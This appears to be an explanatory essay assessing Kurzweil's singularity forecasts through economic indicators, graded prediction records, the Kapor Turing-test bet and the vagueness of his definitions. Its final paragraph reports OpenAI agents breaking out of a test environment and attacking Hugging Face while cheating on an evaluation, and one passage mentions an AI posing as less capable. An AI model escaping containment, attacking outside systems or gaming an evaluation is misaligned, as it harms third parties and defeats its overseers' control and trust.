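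For the two positive tests, he extended the trends to see when they would reach the levels that accompany explosive growth in his model. Capital's share of income would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach its level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The evidence is good for events up to 2015 but much weaker for what comes next. Nordhaus used straight-line projections to date an event that is an accelerating curve in his own model. The two positive results could also have other causes. He noted that rising house prices and measurement errors might account for much of the growth in capital's share.

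### What GDP leaves out

Kurzweil once expected the gains to appear in ordinary economic statistics. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank FAI, quotes a passage from his 2001 essay in which he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. From 2002 to 2024 it grew that fast only twice, in 2004 and in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil dropped the passage from later printings of the essay.

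In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that the gains are real but that GDP omits them. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid $3.1 million for a computer that he used as a student, and GDP rose by that amount. A modern phone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds a few hundred dollars to GDP. Many digital services add almost nothing because they are free. Kurzweil estimates their value by pricing the time people spend on them at the minimum wage. By this method, Facebook was worth $287 billion to Americans in 2020, and all social media more than $1 trillion a year.

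He has a point, since a free map or encyclopedia makes people better off. But $1 trillion was about 5 percent of American GDP in 2019. If that value had built up over 15 years, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to growth each year. The true gain is probably smaller, because people also enjoyed the television and conversation that social media replaced. The method also counts a more addictive app as more valuable.

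Nordhaus tried to estimate how large the error could be. Businesses buy about three-quarters of all information technology, and if statisticians underestimate how good it is, the benefit is still counted in the output of the airlines and factories that use it. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Even if the official figures understated productivity growth in those products by ten percentage points a year, overall growth would be only 0.25 points too low. (His 2017 paper gives 0.025, which is an arithmetic slip.) His calculation starts from what people pay, so it can't determine the value of free services. But for the statistics to be missing a singularity, the unmeasured value would have to be many times larger than either his figure or Kurzweil's.

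### Productivity since the arrival of generative AI

Nordhaus's data end before ChatGPT and its rivals arrived. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates his approach with 12 monthly indicators, including three of his original tests (productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital). The researchers dropped the elasticity test and the test for hidden productivity because nobody produces timely figures for them. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because Nordhaus expected it to rise as a singularity approached, whereas they think it would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

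In July 2026 the Lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six indicators were neutral, including output and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence: interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of investment in computing equipment and software. Two gave strong evidence: capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets.

The Lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an old trend that continues can count as evidence. Both strong results continue trends that began before 2010. If all 12 indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would have scored mild or strong by chance. Six scored that high, which is suggestive, but several of the six overlap.

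Figures for the third quarter of 2026 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) are consistent with this. Workers received 52.7 percent of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Even so, at the pace Nordhaus measured, capital's share would take about 70 more years to reach his 80 percent threshold. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

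Short-term figures are too noisy to show much more. The Bureau first reported that productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, then revised the figure to 2.4 percent. It put growth in that quarter alone at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. FAI calculates that even a quarter with 5 percent GDP growth would be within the normal range for the American economy, while one with 10 percent would not.

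The clearest gains are in the industries closest to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. But output per worker in this sector rose by an average of 7.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2026, and the sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers. It produces roughly 5 to 6 percent of American output, so the six percentage points above its average add about a third of a percentage point to national growth.

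Economists disagree about how much of this to credit to AI. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded that AI was making a large contribution, noting that technology companies were producing more with fewer staff (Fortune, 2026). He thought that overhiring during the pandemic could explain their earlier job cuts but not the continuing ones. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see a smaller effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that most of the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI had spread, though they expect large and lasting gains eventually.

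The Federal Reserve paper also shows that inputs have grown much faster than outcomes. It cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year, and it mentions that AI has apparently resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Investment in data centres has surged, reversing the decline in computers' share of capital that Mason and Nordhaus noticed. So far, one of the most visible effects on people who don't use AI has been higher prices for memory chips and other things.

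Surveys of firms help to explain the gap. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

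Many firms use AI, but few use it for much of the day. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was used in only 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025. Doubling what people produced in those hours would have raised total output by 5.7 percent. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and firms may need years to reorganise around them, as they did with earlier computers. Today's small effects are therefore weak evidence about how large the change will eventually be.

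### Why slow tasks limit the whole

A reader of Quiggin's original post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), compared the economy with a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can go *k* times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

Making 90 percent of a job a thousand times faster makes the whole job almost 10 times faster. Making that part a million times faster still can't speed up the whole job more than 10 times, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

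The same rule applies to Kurzweil's scientists, who think a million times faster than people and produce a century of progress in an hour. If just 1 percent of a century's work were things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as waiting to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks, the century of progress would take a year. That would still be very fast, but almost 9,000 times slower than he imagines.

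The limit disappears if machines can do everything. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, and cutting it to none makes the output per pilot infinite. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) similarly concludes that growth across the whole economy would rise dramatically, even without faster invention, if machines could carry out all of production, including making more machines.

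AI that can do 95 percent of tasks might therefore change the economy far less than AI that can do all of them, even if the two score almost the same on tests of ability. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks how close the economy is to full automation by tracing the money spent on a product through its whole supply chain and calculating the share that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines without human labour. In electronics, the industry that makes computers, the share is flat or falling slightly.

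## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions been?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described how computers would change daily life by 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, so people can check whether faster computing reached classrooms, hospitals and roads when he said it would. Estimates of his success rate range from 7 to 94 percent.

### Kurzweil's own scores

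Kurzweil originally counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the book. He judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a total of 102, or 94 percent. John Rennie reports these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, but he thinks loopholes in the wording protect many of the predictions from failure.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, scored the same book again and this time counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, the figure his admirers often quote.

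Many of Kurzweil's verdicts on his own predictions are generous. He marked correct his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, partly because people carried phones in their pockets, and illustrated it with a travel jacket that had 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and called this essentially correct. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and expected multi-core chips to take the total past twelve.

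Kurzweil also had some fair complaints about his critics. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest. Other critics said in 2009 that translating telephones did not exist, a few months before several translation apps went on sale.

Other futurists who grade their own forecasts get similar results. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66 percent of his team's forecasts for 2025 correct and another 22 percent essentially correct, for a total of 88 percent.

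### Independent judges

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two larger tests. He began by grading ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. If every prediction had the same independent chance of success, and Armstrong began with no opinion about that chance, this result would imply a success rate of about 55 percent and a less than 1 percent chance that the true rate was 86 percent or more.

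For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and from a futurology forum on Reddit. Eighteen people signed up, and nine judged statements. Each received the list in a different random order and marked statements as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. One person judged all 172, and the nine gave 531 verdicts in total.

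Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, so a statement counted as true if it had happened by 2011. He told the judges to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing it. Ambiguous statements did not get the benefit of the doubt, and statements were not marked down for being obvious.

Forty-two percent of the verdicts were true or weakly true, and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Its results are weaker evidence because its members chose which statements to judge and could see each other's answers.

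Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, with 105 statements and 34 judges, who gave 3,078 verdicts. He told them to ignore the effects of the pandemic. According to Slashdot, the judges called 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecidable, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate over twenty years than over ten.

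The judges often disagreed. The standard deviation of their scores for a statement averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.4 if the scores had been spread evenly over all five answers. The judges who assessed a statement were unanimous in only five cases, and they called all five statements false.

A stricter review, published online in 2022, compared Kurzweil with other well-known futurists. The reviewer took a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, left out those too vague to judge, and found 4 of the remaining 59 correct, or 7 percent. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the same list to support the 86 percent figure.

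| Scoring | Year the predictions were for | Number of predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, original count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | up to 6% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Strict review, 2022 | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

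The 7 percent looks less damning beside the same reviewer's scores for other futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon got 10 percent. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50 percent, but he had made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years of the software industry, where he worked. Nobody asked ordinary people in 1999 to predict 2019 and graded them the same way, though Armstrong suspected that most would have done much worse than Kurzweil.

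### Why the scores differ so much

The four counts of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 range from 108 to 172, although they all cover the same short part of one book. How a grader divides the text can decide the result. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's judges marked the first claim false and the second true. The passage is wrong if graded as one prediction but half right if graded as two. The claim about local roads was the easier one, and it predicted no change.

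Splitting a prediction into several statements can also lower a forecaster's score. If four statements all assume that people wear computer displays on their eyes, one mistake produces four failures. Similarly, a thousand predictions about the speed of computers would almost all succeed or fail together. The number of correct statements is therefore a poor guide to how many independent things Kurzweil got right.

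Graders also disagree about how to treat late predictions. Kurzweil expected the top supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second. IBM's Sequoia, built to reach that speed, began operating in 2012. Kurzweil describes his prediction as a few years off and argues that his book dated things only by decade. Under Armstrong's two-year allowance, the prediction would still be false. The fastest computer in late 2009 had about a tenth of the predicted speed. When something doubles every year, a three-year delay means a shortfall of a factor of eight, so even a small error in the date can mean a large error in the predicted size.

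Some predictions described things that already existed. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants in 2019. Surgeons were already fitting them, and the number of users kept growing steadily. The 2022 reviewer counted this as correct but complained that most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were dull, such as that the world economy would keep growing. Armstrong's rules gave full credit to such predictions, partly because things that look obvious now may not have looked obvious in 1999.

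Measured accuracy also depends on who chooses the predictions. Armstrong took every predictive statement he could find in the relevant chapters, including the dull ones. Wikipedia editors have more reason to list flying cars than continued economic growth. Their list also left out Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which came true in 1997, and his far less successful forecasts of life expectancy.

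One prediction for 2009 shows the combined effect of these choices. Kurzweil wrote that cables would be disappearing and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless.

| Rule | Question the grader asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change (Kurzweil) | Are cables becoming less common? | Correct |
| Overall balance (Armstrong's own trial) | Did it come true more than it failed? | Weakly true |
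| Every part as written (2022 review) | Are cables going, and do all these devices work without them? | False |

Kurzweil pointed out that he never said the cables would be gone. Armstrong saw cables around his own desk but gave some credit for the spread of wireless devices. The strict reviewer found that cables were not close to disappearing even by 2022. A reader who checked each device judged Kurzweil clearly right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three, which would be a score of one in five. All of these assessments rest on the same facts, and the strict reading is the most useful to someone deciding in 1999 whether to invest in a cable factory.

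How graders combine their verdicts can also change the result. Armstrong's percentages are shares of verdicts, not of predictions. *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* gives the average score for each of the 105 statements about 2019. Only 3 of these averages, or 3 percent, round to "true", although 12 percent of the verdicts were "true". The 2022 reviewer complained that some readers had mistaken the 12 percent for the share of predictions that came true, which makes Kurzweil look more accurate. But averaging moves scores towards the middle, so it also lowers the share of "false" ratings. Only 32 averages, or 30 percent, round to "false", compared with about half of the verdicts. By either method, "false" is far more common than "true".

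### Where he goes wrong

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his software predictions were much more accurate. Carbon nanotube computers, which he expected to be standard by 2019, were still nowhere near ready in 2020. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all become good enough for everyday use, though some only just before his deadline.

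The individual scores for 2019 partly support this. Most of the five statements that every judge rejected were about virtual reality or artificial touch. In one, phone calls project such realistic images into people's eyes that they can't tell whether the other person is in the room. In another, an "all-enveloping tactile environment" is widely available and fully convincing. Both depend on new physical equipment that many people would have to buy and wear.

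But Kurzweil got some hardware predictions right and some software predictions badly wrong. The predictions for 2009 that he could fairly call correct included much lighter portable computers, memory with no moving parts, and music and films delivered as files over wireless networks. These were improvements to products that people already wanted. He also expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009, which even he marked only partially correct. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* (2017), called the prediction "a really big miss". Speech recognition worked quite well on Kling's phone, but he still found dictation awkward for writing a blog.

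Kling found similar delays in education and medicine. Distance learning took off a few years after 2009 and still made most teachers and students uncomfortable, and doctors were only starting to treat patients remotely. In each case the equipment existed well before most people had any reason to change their habits. Kurzweil is good at forecasting what computers will be able to do with information but poor at forecasting how soon people will rearrange their lives around it. His errors therefore occur where outcome measures lag behind input measures.

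Medicine shows how large that gap can be. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's expected remaining years would increase as they aged. American life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the rise did not speed up. The computing trends he relied on continued, and DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper, but testing a drug still takes years. Kurzweil now expects people to start gaining more than a year of life expectancy per year, which he calls "longevity escape velocity", around the end of the 2020s.

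### The 2019 predictions in late 2026

Armstrong's second study checked Kurzweil's predictions against the world as it was just before language models became part of daily life. Several predictions that looked far-fetched then have since come true, so the study's results don't give his current score.

| Prediction for 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtual artists emerge in every field of the arts | True: AI produces pictures, songs, video and fiction |
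| People begin to have deep relationships with automated personalities | True of a minority, some of whom want rights for AI |
| Simulated people handle most business transactions and enquiries | Partly true: chatbots answer a huge number of questions, but few purchases involve one |
| Simulated teachers provide most learning | False, though many students use AI for schoolwork |
| Computers do most of the driving | False, though driverless taxis operate in a number of cities |
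| Household robots are everywhere and reliable | False |
| Virtual reality includes fully convincing touch | False |
| Nanotubes have replaced silicon in computers | False |

The 2022 review rejected Kurzweil's prediction about virtual artists as "not even close in spirit" for 2019. Image generators that anyone could use arrived in 2022, so his forecast was off by only a few years. He made it when most computers could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

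The changes since 2019 fit the pattern in his errors. The predictions that came true mostly need only a screen and an internet connection, while those that are still false mostly need new machines in homes, on roads or on people's bodies. His prediction that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019 came true in much of the world for several months in 2020, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic rather than better technology. Most pupils then went back to their classrooms.

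### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is still unresolved. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The winnings will go to charity.

Their test is much harder than a short chat. Three judges each interview every candidate by text for two hours. The candidates are one computer and three people trying to show that they are human. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people.

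Machines have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. The two hours of expert questioning in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor would give a machine far more chances to make a mistake, but AI has improved a great deal since 2025, and Kurzweil now looks more likely to win.

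The biggest obstacle may be that the machines know too much. According to The New Republic, Kurzweil says in his 2024 book that an AI has to make itself seem less capable to pass as human. A candidate that can discuss tax law in forty languages and reply in a second is obviously not a person. An AI could therefore lose the bet for reasons that have little to do with a lack of intelligence.

Kurzweil treats passing a demanding Turing test as the sign that AI has reached human level, and he expects both by 2029. AI has advanced too unevenly for a single date to mark when it reaches human level. By late 2026 it could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but no robot could reliably clean the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. His forecast of 2029 is reasonable, and may even prove too late, if "human level" means the ability to do most intellectual work as well as a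 competent professional, but it looks too early if the term also covers every physical task a person can do.

In a film Kurzweil made about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil says that Kapor would then win their bet, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics thought he was wrong by centuries, not by four years. He has a strong case on this forecast, because Aaronson's guess of many centuries or millennia is already much further from the truth than Kurzweil's date is likely to be.

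But the argument works only for events whose size doesn't depend on when they happen. A machine that passes the test in 2033 is much the same achievement as one that passes in 2029. A cure for ageing that comes later than Kurzweil expected does less good, because it can't help someone who died in 2030 and would have been saved had it come on time.

### What small predictions say about a very large one

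A correct prediction about a gadget is weak evidence for the Singularity, because the gadget would probably have arrived anyway. Suppose that someone in 1999 gave the Singularity a 20 percent chance of happening by 2045. Suppose they also thought that electronic books had a 90 percent chance of succeeding by about 2009 if the Singularity was coming, and an 80 percent chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the success of electronic books should have raised their estimate of the Singularity to:

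(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

That is a gain of two percentage points. A hundred similar successes wouldn't add much more if they all depended on the same trend in the price of computing. Failures of this kind are just as uninformative, because people could merge with machines even if printers still had cables.

Predictions of necessary steps are much better evidence. Kurzweil's Singularity requires machines that think at least as well as people, medicine that can rebuild the body, and connections between brains and computers. On machine intelligence, his 1999 forecast has held up better than those of most experts who criticised it. On medicine, he has had to move his date for escape velocity by nearly twenty years. He expects the connections between brains and computers in the 2030s, so it is too early to judge that forecast. So far, his record gives much more support to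 the claim that AI will greatly increase what people can do than to the claim that it will soon change people themselves.

Some of his readers suggest that everything he predicts may happen ten years late, or take twice as long as he expects, but neither correction fits all of his predictions. Conversational AI is roughly on schedule, virtual artists came a few years late, convincing artificial touch is late by an unknown amount, and the nanotube computer may never replace silicon. A ten-year delay would make his picture of 2019 accurate in 2029 and move the Singularity, as forecast in his 2005 book, to 2055. Doubling the time would change those dates to 2039 and 2085.

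## Are Kurzweil's claims too vague to test?

Critics say Kurzweil's individual predictions have loopholes, which helps to explain why estimates of his accuracy run from 7 to 94 percent. He could have closed most of the loopholes by adding a number to each prediction. Critics also complain that he never states a threshold for the Singularity itself. This is harder to fix, because someone would have to decide what counts as a transformation of human life.

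### Computers that disappear

In February 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that computers would "disappear" by 2010. They would be small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings, and would write images directly onto people's retinas. In IEEE Spectrum, Rennie considers two readings of this prediction. Taken literally, it was false, since people still had computers on their desks in 2010. A looser reading is that phones, tablets and cars would take over jobs that only computers used to do. In that sense the prediction had already come true when Kurzweil made it, because Microsoft had released pocket and tablet versions of Windows by 2001 and the BlackBerry smartphone had appeared in 2002.

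Kurzweil's 2005 book contains a similar prediction, that computers arriving around 2010 would be "essentially invisible". In his 2010 review of his own record, he marks it correct, citing 3.8 billion embedded processors shipped in 2009, 30 or more computers in a typical car, and about 25 million processors a year going into clothing. He says this was not the case when he wrote the prediction. A large rise in those counts would avoid Rennie's dilemma, because the prediction would then be neither false in 2010 nor already true in 2005. But he gives no earlier counts to show the size of the rise, and the prediction didn't specify how large a rise would be enough.

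The dilemma works better against some predictions than others.

| Prediction | Loose reading | When that became true | Strict reading | True on time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear by 2010 | Small devices do the work of computers | Before he said it | People no longer see computers | No |
| Displays in eyeglasses are in use in 2009 | Somebody uses them | Before he said it | Many people wear them | No |
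| Telephone translation is "commonly used" in 2009 | People can buy it | Late 2009 | Callers often rely on it | No |

Kurzweil defended his prediction about eyeglass displays by saying he never claimed they would be common. His original wording, which the blog Rad Geek reprints, supports him, since he wrote only that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used". In nearby sentences he calls spoken interfaces "ubiquitous" and says that people "routinely" read books on screens, so he could have chosen a stronger word. But with such weak wording he predicted almost nothing, because the researcher Steve Mann was already wearing a computer display on his glasses in the 1990s.

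Kurzweil's prediction about translating telephones is better than Rennie allows. Laboratories in Japan, Germany and the United States had demonstrated such telephones by 1993, but Kurzweil acknowledges that nobody could buy one until the apps of late 2009. Even the loose reading was false in 1999 and could easily have stayed false for another decade, so the prediction was risky. It failed because it said the technology would be "commonly" used, and an app a few weeks old was not yet in common use.

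### Kurzweil's reply

Most of the defences Rennie attacks come from a note Kurzweil sent to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had suggested in January 2010 that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil objected that Anissimov had picked seven out of 108, and said reviews should avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words and of current reality. Rennie found this hard to reconcile with defences that depend on the exact wording of a sentence.

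In October 2010, shortly before Rennie's article appeared, Kurzweil published his full review. In it, he repeatedly counted a few examples as enough to confirm a prediction if he hadn't said how common something would be. He had predicted that lifetime patient records "are maintained in computer databases", and he marked this correct because 38 percent of American doctors used full or partial electronic records. He pointed out that he hadn't said the practice would be common. But most readers would take the sentence as a description of normal practice, just as they would take "people commute by car" to mean that commuting by car is common.

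Kurzweil graded himself more strictly when his wording said how often something would happen. He had written that doctors would routinely consult expert systems, "generally" by voice, and he gave himself only partial credit because voice was not yet the usual method. He admitted that the 2005 version of the eyeglasses prediction was unclear about whether the displays would exist, be common or be everywhere. He still marked it "essentially correct" because he thought they would probably become common within a couple of years.

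Kurzweil sometimes narrowed his claims when he restated them. He told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers. In the October review, he said that most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were three-dimensional. Both he and Rennie cite forecasts that stacked chips would still have only a small share of most of the market in 2015.

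Another loophole is to have a fictional character make the forecast. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes conversations with an imaginary woman from the future. She tells Kurzweil that new drugs, especially ones that cut off a tumour's blood supply, have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer, and that his own forecast was too cautious. He answers that he wasn't willing to predict this. If the drugs had worked that well, readers would have remembered the forecast as a success, but since the drugs fell short, nobody can count it as a mistake.

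Rennie's weakest complaint is about Kurzweil's 1990 forecast that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and information services around the world. Rennie shows that the French were already doing much of this on Minitel, a network with almost three million terminals by 1987. That makes the forecast less original, but it doesn't make it more vague. Kurzweil was also right about something that informed people doubted at the time. Rennie quotes a 1987 newspaper article which said that the American version of this vision had "proved illusory".

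Much of Kurzweil's objection to the article concerned the word "foolproof". On 30 December 2010 the magazine explained that Rennie had never used the word and that an editor had inserted it by mistake. The correction removes that exaggeration but doesn't change the article's examples.

The Long Now Foundation, which hosts Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, said that judging such predictions can be "sticky". Their bet will be much easier to settle because they agreed on detailed rules in advance.

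### When does the law apply?

Kurzweil considers the trends in his charts perhaps his most important predictions, and they are also his most testable. In 2010 he described the growth in computing per dollar as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential, and said that wars and recessions had not disturbed it. Those claims could turn out false, and the claim of doubly exponential growth has not held up, because the later figures in his 2024 book fit ordinary exponential growth better.

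The scope of the law is less clear. Kurzweil says it applies only to information technologies. He mentions critics who ask why razors went from one blade to two to four but not to eight, and replies that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology. If the only sign that something has become an information technology is that it starts to improve exponentially, no technology could count as evidence against the law.

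He does offer an independent reason for the distinction. Storing or sending a bit takes very little material and energy, so engineers can keep making the technology smaller and cheaper. A razor can't keep shrinking because it has to fit a face. This gives a rough way to classify a technology before looking at its record.

Kurzweil also classified medicine as an information technology in advance, writing in 2010 that medicine and human biology had "just undergone a grand transformation" into one. That commits him to predicting rapid exponential progress in medicine from about 2010. DNA sequencing has made such progress, but life expectancy has not, and the law doesn't include a rule for which of the two to check.

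### What the definition leaves open

Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity requires change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, but he gives no threshold for any part of this definition.

Kurzweil's phrase "so rapid" could mean almost any speed. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he says, technology will advance about 23 times as fast in 2045 as it did in 2000. By the same rule, it advanced about 23 times as fast in 2000 as in 1955. Few people think the second half of the twentieth century was a singularity, so the pace alone can't make 2045 special.

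"So deep" is just as vague. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other very important ways the decade will probably be wildly different from any earlier time. A reader in 2040 could hardly find evidence against both claims at once.

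The definition also doesn't specify whose life has to change. Altman expects many people to live much as they do now while "at least some people" choose to connect their brains to computers. If one person in a thousand did so by 2045, at least eight million people would have merged with machines, but everyone else might know about it only from the news. Kurzweil could count this as the start of the Singularity even if critics thought human life had hardly changed.

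Irreversibility is the hardest part of the definition to check. Farming became irreversible once there were too many people for hunting and gathering to feed, but nobody in its early centuries could have known this would happen. A change can also be permanent for a society while individuals can still give it up, as a woman can stop taking the contraceptive pill. Anyone testing the definition would have to say whether people must be unable to go back or merely unwilling, and how long to wait before deciding.

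One reviewer of *The Singularity Is Near* complained that this definition is vaguer than earlier ones, which tied the singularity to machines more intelligent than people. Good's version is easier to refute. His ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, so a single activity at which people still do better would show that it hasn't arrived. But Good's definition doesn't require anyone's life to change. Kurzweil's definition is about human life, which is what most people care about, but it doesn't provide a clear test.

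### Is the 2045 ratio a threshold?

Kurzweil's best defence is that he also gives a number, predicting that machine intelligence will be a billion times human intelligence in 2045. Observers could test this by multiplying the number of chips made that year by their speed and comparing the result with his estimate for ten billion brains.

That would test the hardware. A world in 2045 could reach the ratio but use most of its computing power to generate personalised films, while people live about as long as they do now and work much the same hours. Another world could reach only a thousandth of the ratio but have AI that has cured most diseases and doubled the human lifespan. The first world would count as the Singularity under the ratio, but almost everyone who cares about Kurzweil's forecast would choose the second.

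The number could still be useful if Kurzweil kept it separate from the definition. He could define the Singularity by the ratio, which would make "the Singularity will transform human life" a prediction that can fail, or by the transformation, in which case the ratio would only help to forecast the date. Either way, he needs a separate measure of the transformation. In his 2010 review he goes further and writes that people can ultimately expand their intelligence "trillions fold", probably late this century, but he doesn't say what a trillionfold increase would let a person do that a billionfold increase would not.

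### Has the singularity already begun?

Altman opens his essay by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit", but doesn't define it. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman is more cautious, writing later in the essay that AI tools help researchers build better AI but that this is only a "larval version" of self-improvement.

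Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, used the same image differently. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that "we have entered" the singularity, and LaPresse (2026) quotes him describing it as a point of no return, like an event horizon. A few weeks later, Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network* that Musk saw a website where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity. In July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity."

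Electrek (2026) notes that Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive by 2025. When it didn't, he changed the date to 2026. AGI is a loose term too, but that forecast had a deadline it could be checked against, unlike his statements about having entered the singularity.

Kurzweil had used the event horizon differently in his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, where he said the singularity is like an event horizon because it is difficult, though not impossible, to see past it. The three men therefore use one metaphor for the start of a process, a loss of control over whether to go back, and a limit on forecasting. The physics suits a claim without a threshold, because an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. The horizon's exact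 position also depends on what falls in later, so no measurement made at the time could locate it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a weaker claim when he closed Google's developer conference in May 2026. He said that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that his team had debated the line beforehand. In a later conversation reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills. That claim can't be tested until 2036, and even then the result will depend on how large the later changes turn out to be.

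The strongest denials came after Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. OpenAI agents had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group as saying that a singularity would require AI to escape, set its own goals and sustain itself. These agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

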